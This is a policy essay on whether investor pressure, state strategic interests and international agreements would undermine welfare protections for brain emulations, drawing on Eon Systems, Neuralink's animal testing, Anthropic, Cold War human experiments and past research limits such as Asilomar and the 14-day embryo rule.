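Eon has raised very little money for what it wants to do. One of its investors, Untapped Ventures, announced a seed round of $3.5 million led by Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology. The 2025 survey of the field budgeted $1 billion for a mouse connectome alone, nearly 300 times as much. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that Eon was starting to raise more just after the fly demonstration. The page is a weak source that misspells the company's name throughout, but its report is plausible because Eon could hardly emulate a mouse brain without new investors.

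Merge, a company that plans to build devices connecting brains to computers, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The company isn't trying to emulate brains, but its funding shows how much money a persuasive story about brains can attract.

Eon Systems' deadline for building a digital twin of a mouse has slipped. Its July 2025 job advertisement, *Scientist/Senior Scientist*, promised one "within the next two years", or by mid-2027. Eight months later, in March 2026, The Decoder again reported a two-year target, which moved the deadline to March 2028. Other researchers had just spent nine years mapping part of a mouse's visual system, as Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* pointed out. Slipping deadlines are normal in start-ups, but they matter here because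 a company that has promised investors a mouse in two years has almost no time for anything optional.

Eon's investors may not be able to tell what is feasible. Untapped Ventures' announcement refers to "the recent completion of a mouse brain map" with about 75 million neurons, but researchers had mapped only about a cubic millimetre of a mouse brain. An investor that makes this mistake is unlikely to notice if a promise about welfare is empty. Untapped also says it looks for founders with an "urgency to move fast".

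Eon's mission gives it a further reason to hurry. Its chief executive, Andregg, presents emulation as an answer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that a few laboratories are now building opaque AI systems while everyone else hopes for the best. In his view, an accurate emulation of a person would keep that person's values and could run fast enough to keep up with AI. Anyone who believes this must think that every month of delay leaves humanity more exposed.

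This weakens the protection that a public benefit charter might otherwise give. Eon's job advertisements describe its mission as the "safe and scalable development of brain emulation technology to empower humanity". If the purpose in its charter is similar, a board deciding whether to pause for the sake of emulated mice could conclude that both the stockholders' interests and the public benefit favour carrying on.

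In the same announcement, however, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". He added that people who build such beings have to care about them, starting "at the smallest scale". This goes well beyond what American or European welfare law requires of people who experiment on living fruit flies.

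A rich environment would probably improve the video of this fly more than it would change anything inside the fly. Eon Systems explained in its technical account two days later that the model largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, and that activity in its visual system is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. The account doesn't mention the fly's welfare, but it describes inputs for bitter tastes and discusses making the fly flee from looming objects, a response the team had not yet connected to the body. If the model can feel anything at all, a policy on when to frighten it would probably matter more than the scenery, and Eon doesn't seem to have published one.

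Little binds the company to what Andregg wrote. "Working to" sets no date or standard. A stockholder with 2 per cent of the shares could sue the directors for ignoring the fly, but would almost certainly lose. Securities law punishes false statements that matter to investors, and few investors will have bought shares because of the fly's surroundings. The remaining constraints are Andregg's own convictions and the opinions of people the company needs. Anders Sandberg, one of the advisers Andregg thanks, proposed treating emulated animals like the animals they copy, so a public objection from him would be embarrassing.

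No further news of the fly's environment seems to have appeared. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a business article from 6 December, still described the March demonstration and the fly's inability to remember.

For now, Eon's plans affect living mice more than emulations. The July advertisement was for someone to operate on mice, inject viruses into them and run a breeding colony, while "ensuring the health and welfare of the animals". Eon Systems' *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025), posted a month later, lists writing study protocols that cover ethical considerations among the job's duties. Both statements are encouraging, but if Eon works on mice with only its investors' money, no federal inspector will check whether it acts on them.

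### One model, two descriptions

Critics of the fly announcement blamed it on the need for money. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues, fairly sympathetically, that start-ups need investment, that investment follows excitement, and that headlines create excitement while careful caveats don't. The Carboncopies Foundation was harsher, warning against risking the whole field's credibility for "a single company's investment round".

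Their complaint was about scientific honesty, but it also matters for welfare. Investors reward a company for saying that its model is a real animal, while a welfare law that applied only to faithful emulations would give it a reason to deny this. The company might then call the same model an upload in its pitch to investors and a crude approximation in its letter to the regulator. Both descriptions could be defensible, since a model can be faithful in some respects and crude in others.

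Eon is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is, and has said it will ask for comments. The field needs such a framework, but officials with no definition of their own may borrow whichever one exists, so it would be better if people without shares in an emulation company helped write it.

The history of Nectome suggests that scientists and universities can also put pressure on such companies. Nectome, led by Aurelia Song, whom Untapped Ventures lists as Eon's chief scientific officer, preserves brains in the hope that someone will later recover their memories. In 2018 it was taking deposits from people who wanted their brains preserved, a procedure that would have to begin while they were still alive and would kill them. Neuroscientists objected, and within weeks the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research contract with Nectome, although no new law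 had been passed and the company's investors had not acted. Nectome survived the loss of this prestigious partner.

### Neuralink

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes implants that read signals from the brain. Although it isn't an emulation company, its staff put electrodes into the brains of living animals, as emulation researchers do. Journalists have seen some of its internal records.

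In December 2022 Reuters reported that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018. According to Mezha.Media's summary of the report, these included more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys, and the company had passed every inspection by the US Department of Agriculture. The total proves little by itself. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink under federal investigation for animal testing practices* notes that researchers routinely kill animals at the end of an experiment to examine the tissue.

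Reuters identified four Neuralink experiments, involving 86 pigs and two monkeys, that human error had spoiled. In one of them, in 2021, staff put devices of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs. They then had to repeat work, which killed more animals. Some of the more than 20 current and former employees who spoke to Reuters blamed pressure from Elon Musk, who had told staff to work as if they had bombs strapped to their heads. One employee who had asked for more deliberate testing recalled a senior executive replying that Musk's demands for speed made it impossible.

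If these accounts are right, haste harmed the animals and also the company, which lost time repeating experiments. It may therefore be too optimistic to expect developers to protect emulations just because mistreated ones make poor products. Managers in a hurry can neglect care even when it would benefit the company.

It is less clear that investors were responsible. Musk was both the impatient boss and the main investor, having supplied about $100 million of the $158 million that Neuralink had raised by 2019. A rival, Synchron, also has investors, and Reuters reported that it had killed about 80 sheep in developing its implant. The comparison is imperfect because Synchron's device is simpler and reaches the brain through a blood vessel. Still, outside funding evidently doesn't force every company to behave as Neuralink's staff described.

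Neuralink did not respond to requests for comment when the story appeared, according to Fortune (2022). In February 2022, responding to an earlier complaint from a group that opposes animal experiments, the company had said that it was committed to treating animals humanely and that it had put down eight monkeys. It said two of the deaths were planned and vets had advised the other six because of a surgical complication, a failed device and four suspected infections linked to implants. Musk claimed in September 2023 that no monkey had died as a result of a Neuralink implant, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account. Members of Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether he had misled investors. No public finding seems to have followed.

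Regulators found less than the staff complaints might suggest. Reuters had reported that the Agriculture Department's inspector general was investigating Neuralink for possible breaches of the Animal Welfare Act. *Elon Musk's brain chip company has killed so many animals* (Rozsa, 2022) reports that the inspector general's office would neither confirm nor deny this. In July 2023 the Agriculture Secretary told Congress that the department had found no violations beyond a 2019 incident, which the company had already reported, in which a surgeon used an unapproved sealant on a monkey. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors who visited Neuralink's California animal laboratory in June 2023 found poor record-keeping and quality control, including missing calibration records for instruments. The FDA had approved the company's first human trial the month before.

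The staff and the Agriculture Department may both have been right. The Animal Welfare Act covers matters such as housing, pain relief and the approval of experiments. It doesn't limit how many animals a company may use, and a company can legally repeat a botched experiment if its animal care committee approves. Reuters reported in May 2023 that most members of Neuralink's committee were employees, some of whom might own company shares. Of the 1,500 animals, most that weren't sheep, pigs or monkeys were probably rats and mice, which the Act doesn't cover.

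A welfare standard for emulations could have the same weakness. If it regulated how a developer treats each emulation but did not limit repeat runs, a company in a hurry could comply fully while running thousands of badly planned experiments.

The publicity has not visibly held Neuralink back. It raised $280 million in August 2023, eight months after the Reuters story, and $650 million in 2025. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the FDA allowed the company to begin its first pivotal US trial, the kind that can support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people had received implants by then. Some investors may have privately asked for better animal care, but a founder looking at this record would not conclude that animal welfare complaints deter investors.

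### AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is also a public benefit corporation with large investors. In 2023 it pledged not to start training any model without first being able to guarantee good enough safeguards. Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the company dropped this pledge early in 2026. Critics took this as a sign that competition had outweighed principle. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who accepted significant responsibility for the change, published his reasons for it. Whatever the motive, the company had made the pledge on its own and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

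In November 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a company under investor pressure can still choose to pause. But Anthropic was a market leader with plenty of money, and a six-week delay would hurt a start-up with seventeen months of funding far more. An unhappy emulation also doesn't threaten its developer the way an unsafe AI system does.

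Anthropic has also taken some steps for the sake of its models. It has promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of those it has released, and it assesses its models' welfare. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 described the model switching back and forth between answers in apparent distress, but the company still released it. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic acknowledges that commercial pressure makes the conditions of Claude's creation less than ideal, and apologises for any harm this does to Claude. This roughly fits the idea that companies under pressure adopt cheap welfare measures more readily than ones that delay a product, though a single company can't establish the pattern.

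### Laboratories without investors

Brain-technology groups without investors still face deadlines. E11 Bio, founded in 2021, is developing tools for mapping mouse brains as a focused research organisation, a non-profit team with a fixed budget and lifespan. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* explains that such organisations typically start with $50–100 million and must reach specific milestones within five to seven years. E11 therefore has far more time than Eon, and its donors don't expect a profit. It might find a three-month welfare review much easier to accommodate, but it also has to show results before its money runs out.

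Universities compete too, for grants and the credit for publishing first. Atoll Times' *Musk’s Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* (2022) notes that the earliest complaints about Neuralink's animal testing concerned experiments it ran in partnership with the University of California, Davis. PETA's *Monkeys Have Screws Drilled Into Their Brains at the University of Minnesota* alleges that a neuroscientist there drove about 20 screws so far into a monkey's skull that they pierced its brain, then concealed the error for months. PETA's account needs checking against the university's records, but if it is accurate, serious neglect can happen without investors pressing for results.

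The evidence lacks a comparison between similar laboratories with and without investors. Journalists investigated Neuralink because Musk is famous, and nobody has interviewed 20 employees of a less famous company or a typical university department about the same things. Eon's announcements are evidence of what it has promised and what it gains by moving fast, but not of whether a university team would have treated Eon's mice or fly any better.

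Researchers could already make part of this comparison. American laboratories that use animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act must report each year how many they used and how many suffered pain without relief. Researchers could use these reports to compare companies with universities that do similar brain surgery on pigs or monkeys, although each laboratory classifies its own animals' pain. The comparison would leave out mice, which Eon and E11 both work on, because the Act doesn't require anyone to count them.

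## Whether states set welfare limits aside for strategic technology

A company whose investors press it to hurry must still obey the law unless a government exempts it. A government might do this if it came to see emulation as a strategic asset, a technology that it believes will decide its military or economic position relative to rivals.

### What a state could gain

Most of the case for strategic value concerns emulations of skilled people. A state with one good emulation of an engineer could make as many copies as its processors could run. Shulman (2010) suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that the owner could save an emulation at the point in the day when it works best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold. The owner could also test teaching methods or software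 changes on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Shulman expects that most copies with altered software would be impaired or mentally ill.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of copied workers that doubles in size every few weeks. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes emulations that think 1,000 times faster than people and so would gain almost three years of experience in a day.

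At such speeds, even a modest slowdown from regulation would matter. If a lax country's economy doubled every four weeks and a strict country's every six, the lax one would grow 64-fold in 24 weeks and the strict one 16-fold. If they started at the same size, the lax country's economy would then be four times as large. Shulman thinks that other nations "might abandon their regulations to avoid this outcome", or that the less regulated country might spread its values by force.

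Welfare rules usually make a product more expensive without preventing a company from making it. But much of the advantage of brain emulation comes from mass deletion and from experiments that leave copies mentally ill, and a welfare standard would probably forbid both. Shulman answers that owners would select emulations willing to be deleted for a shared cause, but consent that owners have engineered is a weak safeguard.

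Shulman also describes military uses. A government could staff an army or police force with copies of one loyal person and replace each copy before its loyalties drifted. It might also accept losses that no human population would. If a nuclear exchange destroyed 90 per cent of its emulations, it could restore them from stored files once it had new hardware. But Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that emulations crowded into a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, would be very vulnerable in war. The Indian think tank ORF (2026) worries that emulations making military decisions faster than people can would make escalation more likely and blame harder to assign.

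Whether emulation destabilises relations between states may depend on how easy computers are to break into. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could keep control of their processors, and more dangerous if thieves could easily take them over. They tentatively favour open research and free software, provided that the computers running emulations can be secured, since openness may otherwise make matters worse. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slower, because its effects would be more gradual.

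Poor security would also be bad for welfare, since a thief who copied an emulation could run it without any of the protections its owner had promised. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers could build computers with encryption at every level, but that nobody did because such machines were inconvenient. Cloud servers generally decrypted data to process it. Some newer processors protect data while they work on it, but a government that feared theft would probably still keep its emulations in closed facilities that welfare inspectors would find hard to enter.

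### Why emulation might not matter to generals

Other AI may do all these jobs first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that human emulation will very probably arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, because technicians would still have to prepare and image the tissue and would want to test the method on a mouse.

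The memo also estimates that one human emulation would occupy about 20,000 H100 processors, a type widely used for AI, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures imply several thousand processors, partly because they assume chips with more memory. The emulation would run at between one and five times human speed, so work that takes a person an hour would cost $8,000–40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same processors could run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If emulations got 1 per cent of the processors that the memo forecasts worldwide for the end of 2027, there would be about 50 emulations, which is far too few for an army.

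These estimates are rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices they rely on. They also assume today's hardware. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an emulation running at human speed would cost no more than the professional after about 15 years. But other AI would also be cheaper by then, and according to the memo, nobody would choose an emulation unless the job required a human mind.

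According to the memo, emulation would be most valuable if governments agreed to stop developing more advanced AI and the agreement lasted long enough for emulation to mature. A state that could no longer build better AI might turn to emulations instead, so anyone drafting such an agreement would have good reason to include welfare standards for them from the start.

Officials can also treat a technology as strategic because they believe it works, even if it doesn't. From the 1970s until 1995, American military and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million on psychics who claimed to see distant places, partly because they had heard that the Soviet Union was funding similar research. Officials who read that a rival country has uploaded a mouse may likewise act before neuroscientists have checked the claim.

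### Partial emulations

A government could also find uses for this research long before anyone emulates a person. Some critics argue that an accurate model of how neurons learn, for example, would help AI developers even if they understood nothing else about the brain. *Whole brain emulation*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, raises a similar concern about neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying a particular person's brain.

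In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American intelligence agency, launched a programme of roughly $100 million to study how circuits in the cortex compute, hoping to improve machine learning. By 2025, researchers in the programme had mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

The benefit may be small, since the memo estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But if states do pursue brain research for the sake of AI, they will want recordings from live animals and quick tests of crude models. They would then face pressure to relax welfare rules for mice, monkeys and faulty early emulations years before a human emulation exists.

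### Exceptions already in the law

Legislators have already written limited exceptions into some welfare protections. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) generally forbids animal experiments that cause severe, lasting pain that cannot be relieved. Article 55 lets a member state allow one "for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". The state must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states and provide its evidence. The Commission must put the matter to a committee within 30 days, then either authorise the measure for a fixed time or order the state to revoke it. The European Union also bars experiments on great apes, with a similar exception for preserving the species or for an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating disease in people.

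Article 55 doesn't mention defence or competition with other countries. A government that wanted to run painful experiments on monkeys for strategic reasons would have to justify them as science to 26 other governments, some of which might want to refuse.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. *Recital 24* cites the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, as one reason. According to the European Commission, the Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. Emulations in laboratories or in military use could therefore fall outside the Act. The Act contains no welfare rules for AI systems, but if legislators added some, both exemptions would apply unless the new rules overrode them.

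The word "exclusively" narrows the military exemption. A company that sold the same emulation to an army and a bank could not use the exemption for the bank's copy. The boundary may be unclear in practice. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, it is hard to separate national security, which the Act does not cover, from public security.

American law restricts military research on some animals but allows exceptions for national security. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 forbids the Defense Department to conduct or support painful research on cats and dogs (Association of American Universities, *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*). The defense secretary can waive the ban for an experiment that is "in the national security interests of the United States" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). The act also stops the department from shooting dogs, cats,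 primates and marine mammals to train medics (Military Officers Association of America, *Military Ends 'Painful' Experiments on Cats and Dogs*).

This gain for animals came in a defence budget law passed during intense rivalry with China. It covers the animals that voters like best, and medics can practise on simulators instead. The ban on painful research leaves out mice and monkeys, the animals emulation researchers mostly want. Military rules can also loosen. *Victory! The United States Department of Defense Will No Longer Conduct Cruel*, by the campaign group Species Unite, describes an Army policy that lifted an earlier ban and let researchers wound dogs, cats and primates with weapons. The Army later gave way to protests.

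The main American safeguard for research on people is the Common Rule, which requires ethical review and usually informed consent. The Defense Department is among the agencies that adopted the revised version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). But the rule's definition of research, given in the Social Security Administration's *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, excludes authorised operational activities "in support of intelligence, homeland security, defense, or other national security missions". Each agency determines which of its own activities qualify. Agency heads also have the final judgement on what the rule covers, according to a copy from Hancock College, though they must exercise it consistently with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics.

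The Common Rule defines a human subject as "a living individual", so it would probably protect a donor until the scan but not the resulting emulation. In that case, no agency would need an exception to experiment on the emulation.

Congress has set stricter limits elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects*, the Defense Department can't fund experiments on people without first getting informed consent. The secretary can waive this rule only to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the research may directly benefit the subject. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of human subjects for testing of chemical or biological* (2010) contains a 1997 ban on testing chemical or biological agents on civilian populations.

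Before the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration let the Defense Department give soldiers, without their consent, drugs against nerve gas and botulism that were not approved for that use. Congress later tightened the rules. The U.S. Code now requires the department to tell service members about such drugs and record their use. Only the president can waive consent, by determining in writing that asking for it is not in the interests of national security.

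The form of an exception to emulation welfare rules could matter as much as the reasons for it. If a welfare standard excludes defence work, nobody has to ask permission and there is no record, whereas a waiver creates a record and makes someone accountable for the decision. The EU's animal law also sets a time limit on exceptions and gives the other 26 governments a say, although a defence ministry would resist telling them about a secret programme.

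### Radiation and germs

During the Cold War, American officials set aside protections for people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it and set safe limits for bomb workers. Almost none of the patients knew what the injections contained. A presidential committee later identified about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Many used only traces of radioactive material and probably hurt nobody.

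Rules requiring consent for human experiments existed for much of this period. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its contractors to obtain consent. That year one of its officers also ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1953 the Secretary of Defense required written consent for experiments on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but the order was top secret and many of the people it applied to never saw it. From 1960 to 1971, doctors in Cincinnati gave large doses of radiation to about 90 cancer patients while the Defense Department paid for data on how soldiers would fare in a nuclear war. In the early years the doctors used no written consent forms.

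The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons, and then broke it. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme. Biopreparat and related military institutes came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its directors defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

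By contrast, President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected because they wanted to keep the option. He later renounced toxins too. The military destroyed its stockpile within a few years, but in 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison.

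Moral revulsion played some part in Nixon's decision, but the weapons were also of little use to him. Germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are cheap, so developing them further risked showing poorer countries how to match a superpower. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but reached the opposite conclusion. They seem to have believed that the Americans were continuing in secret, and the convention provided for no inspections that could have shown otherwise.

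The plutonium experiments produced information that officials thought they urgently needed and could not get from animals alone. The patients were ill, did not know what was being done to them and could not complain. An emulation would be in an even weaker position, because its owner would control everything it perceived and could delete it afterwards.

On this evidence, a state is more likely to respect a limit when it has another way to get what it wants and doesn't suspect its rivals of cheating. If the memo is right that ordinary AI will outperform emulations, governments will have less reason to override welfare standards. Emulations may be safest if they have no military use. The greatest danger would come from uses that require an emulation, such as interrogating a copy of an enemy official or testing a nerve agent's effects on an emulated brain.

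### Is China the permissive place?

The Chinese government has published more ethical guidance on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a living brain, than people who expect welfare standards to fail might predict. They often assume that the work would go to China, and they have some grounds for this because primate research has moved there.

In its *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission asks researchers to obtain written consent, let participants withdraw at any stage and treat neural recordings as private data. It favours devices that restore lost functions and urges moderation with devices that enhance healthy people. Under the guidelines, animal research should follow the country's existing rules on laboratory animals and the principles of "replacement, reduction, and optimization".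 Researchers should not exaggerate their findings and should promptly correct misleading statements.

The guideline isn't binding, sets no penalties, and doesn't mention military research or emulation. It treats enhancement research as non-invasive, so it has no section on implants for enhancing healthy people. Still, its caution about enhancement contrasts with American practice. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to develop non-surgical interfaces for able-bodied soldiers. China's armed forces may be doing similar work, but they publish much less about it.

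China's government also wants to lead the brain-computer interface industry. In 2025 seven government bodies issued a plan that calls for breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan list brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future, along with quantum computing and nuclear fusion. Local officials who must meet these targets have a reason to approve projects quickly. The 2025 plan concerns medical and consumer devices, but better electrodes and larger recordings would also help emulation researchers.

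Less is known about enforcement. Since December 2023, Chinese rules have required institutions to review ethically sensitive research, with a second review by outside experts for some high-risk work, including clinical trials of certain implanted interfaces. There seems to be no public case of officials punishing a laboratory in this field for mistreating animals. The best-known enforcement case in a neighbouring field is that of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies. The guidelines he had ignored were weak, but after an international scandal a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos.

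That case suggests that Chinese authorities will act when research embarrasses them. An emulation experiment on a private server would be much less likely to cause such a scandal, but that is also true in California, where a company can run an emulated mouse under no welfare rule. The United States is already about as permissive as a country can be about running emulations, so China would have little to offer a developer who wanted to escape regulation at that stage.

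### Export controls

Governments have begun to treat technologies related to brain emulation as strategic. In 2018 the US Commerce Department listed brain-computer interfaces among 14 kinds of emerging technology it might control for national security reasons. In 2021 it asked companies and scientists what such controls should cover. It doesn't seem to have issued a control specific to these interfaces since then, but in December 2021 it restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, saying they used biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry".

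In August 2020 China added several AI technologies, including voice recognition and personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change meant that ByteDance would need the Chinese government's approval to include the app's recommendation algorithm in a sale. It is unclear whether any of the AI entries would cover an emulation.

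None of these measures is about welfare, but they could affect it. An export control makes it harder for a developer to move its model to a permissive country, so it could unintentionally reduce leakage. It wouldn't affect a developer that stays in a home country with weak rules. The control could also make standards harder to agree on, because scientists who can't share data or visit one another's laboratories would find it harder to see how the other side treats its animals and emulations.

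The American request for comments shows that officials were curious about brain-computer interfaces, but they did not follow it with a rule, which suggests that the matter wasn't urgent. No government appears to have singled out emulation for control, so for now it looks like a minor branch of two technologies that states consider strategic.

### Programmes that stay secret

Nobody can say how often states set welfare limits aside, because they can do it in secret. A newspaper reporter in Albuquerque spent years tracing the plutonium patients and publicly identified some of them in 1993, almost half a century after the injections. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years despite its enormous workforce. An emulation programme could be much smaller and run in an ordinary data centre, so one that began today might stay secret for decades.

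A secret program might still leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. In a field as small as brain emulation, colleagues would probably notice if 20 researchers stopped publishing, but finding out how those researchers treated their emulations would be much harder.

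The known cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about Biopreparat and the plutonium injections because they were shocking, and about Nixon's decision because he announced it publicly. When an official quietly turns down a cruel experiment, the refusal seldom becomes public, so restraint may be more common than these cases suggest. Governments could provide better evidence by publishing how often they use their exceptions. A yearly count of waivers under the American ban on painful cat and dog research would show how often officials invoke national security, without revealing military secrets.

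## International agreements and professional rules that limit research

Scientists and governments have tried several times to maintain shared limits on research that some scientists wanted to do. The table compares four attempts old enough to judge.

| Limit | Whom it bound | How breaches came to light | What a breach cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing genes between species (Asilomar, 1975) | At first only volunteers, then anyone with US federal health grants | Colleagues and journalists | Embarrassment or lost grants | Yes, until scientists judged the danger small |
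| Growing human embryos beyond 14 days | Researchers in a dozen or so countries | Licences, inspections, published papers | In Britain, up to ten years in prison | No known breach, but growing pressure to extend it |
| UN declaration on human cloning (2005) | Nobody | No monitoring | Nothing | Not for research on cloned embryos |
| Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo | Researchers under national rules, which were weak in China in 2018 | A journalist and a public register of trials | Three years in prison and a fine | One researcher broke it, and no other case seems to be confirmed |

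### Four earlier limits

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976.

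Inspectors played little part in catching people who broke the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, and suffered little more than embarrassment when *Science* reported it. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with cells altered by recombinant DNA. He did not have his university's approval and lost federal grants as a result, so going abroad did not protect him while he depended on American funding.

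The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, after leading researchers asked them to, would have been among the first people infected if a dangerous organism had escaped. Emulation developers would not be protecting themselves in this way by holding back, so a similar appeal from leading researchers in their field would probably get a weaker response.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos is a closer parallel, because it doesn't protect the researchers. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, traces the limit to Britain's Warnock Committee in 1984, though an American advisory board had suggested the same one in 1979. At about 14 days, the first sign of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagree about how much these changes matter morally, but the days are easy to count.

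For decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab didn't stop any research. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that when Britain agreed to the limit, embryos survived only a few days in culture. The first real test came in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule.

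Calls for a longer limit soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many funders and journals follow, relaxed its recommendation, according to the Progress Educational Trust. It removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and now leaves the decision to countries with public support and suitable laws. Official advisers in the Netherlands have since recommended 28 days, and so has Britain's fertility regulator, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days, but the legal limit in Britain is still 14.

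A limit is easier to agree on before anyone can reach it. No one can yet emulate a mammal, so a rule against running an emulated mammal without a licence would barely affect developers today. They would press for changes once they could build one, but they would have to argue for them in public.

The cloning declaration began as a treaty that France and Germany proposed to the United Nations in 2001 to ban cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The treaty failed after the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and China allowed. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead voted by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a declaration calling on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning" incompatible with human dignity. Britain continued to license research that involved cloning embryos. Nobody has produced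 credible evidence of a cloned baby, but this is probably due more to the high failure rate of cloning in animals than to the declaration.

Governments held out for a total ban and so lost a treaty on the part they all agreed about. Campaigners for emulations could make the same mistake by demanding a ban on all artificial consciousness when most governments might accept a ban on painful experiments on emulated monkeys.

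He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, broke a norm that nearly all scientists in his field accepted. A summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no criminal penalty. Chinese investigators found that He had forged ethical approval. He also cited a 2017 report by the American national academies, which had said such editing might be permissible one day. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, but none made it public. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* broke the news in November 2018 after finding the trial in a Chinese register.

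The court sent He to prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and it gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Since March 2021 Chinese law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting edited embryos. But investors have become interested in embryo editing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will first establish whether the technique is safe.

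### Lab-grown brain tissue

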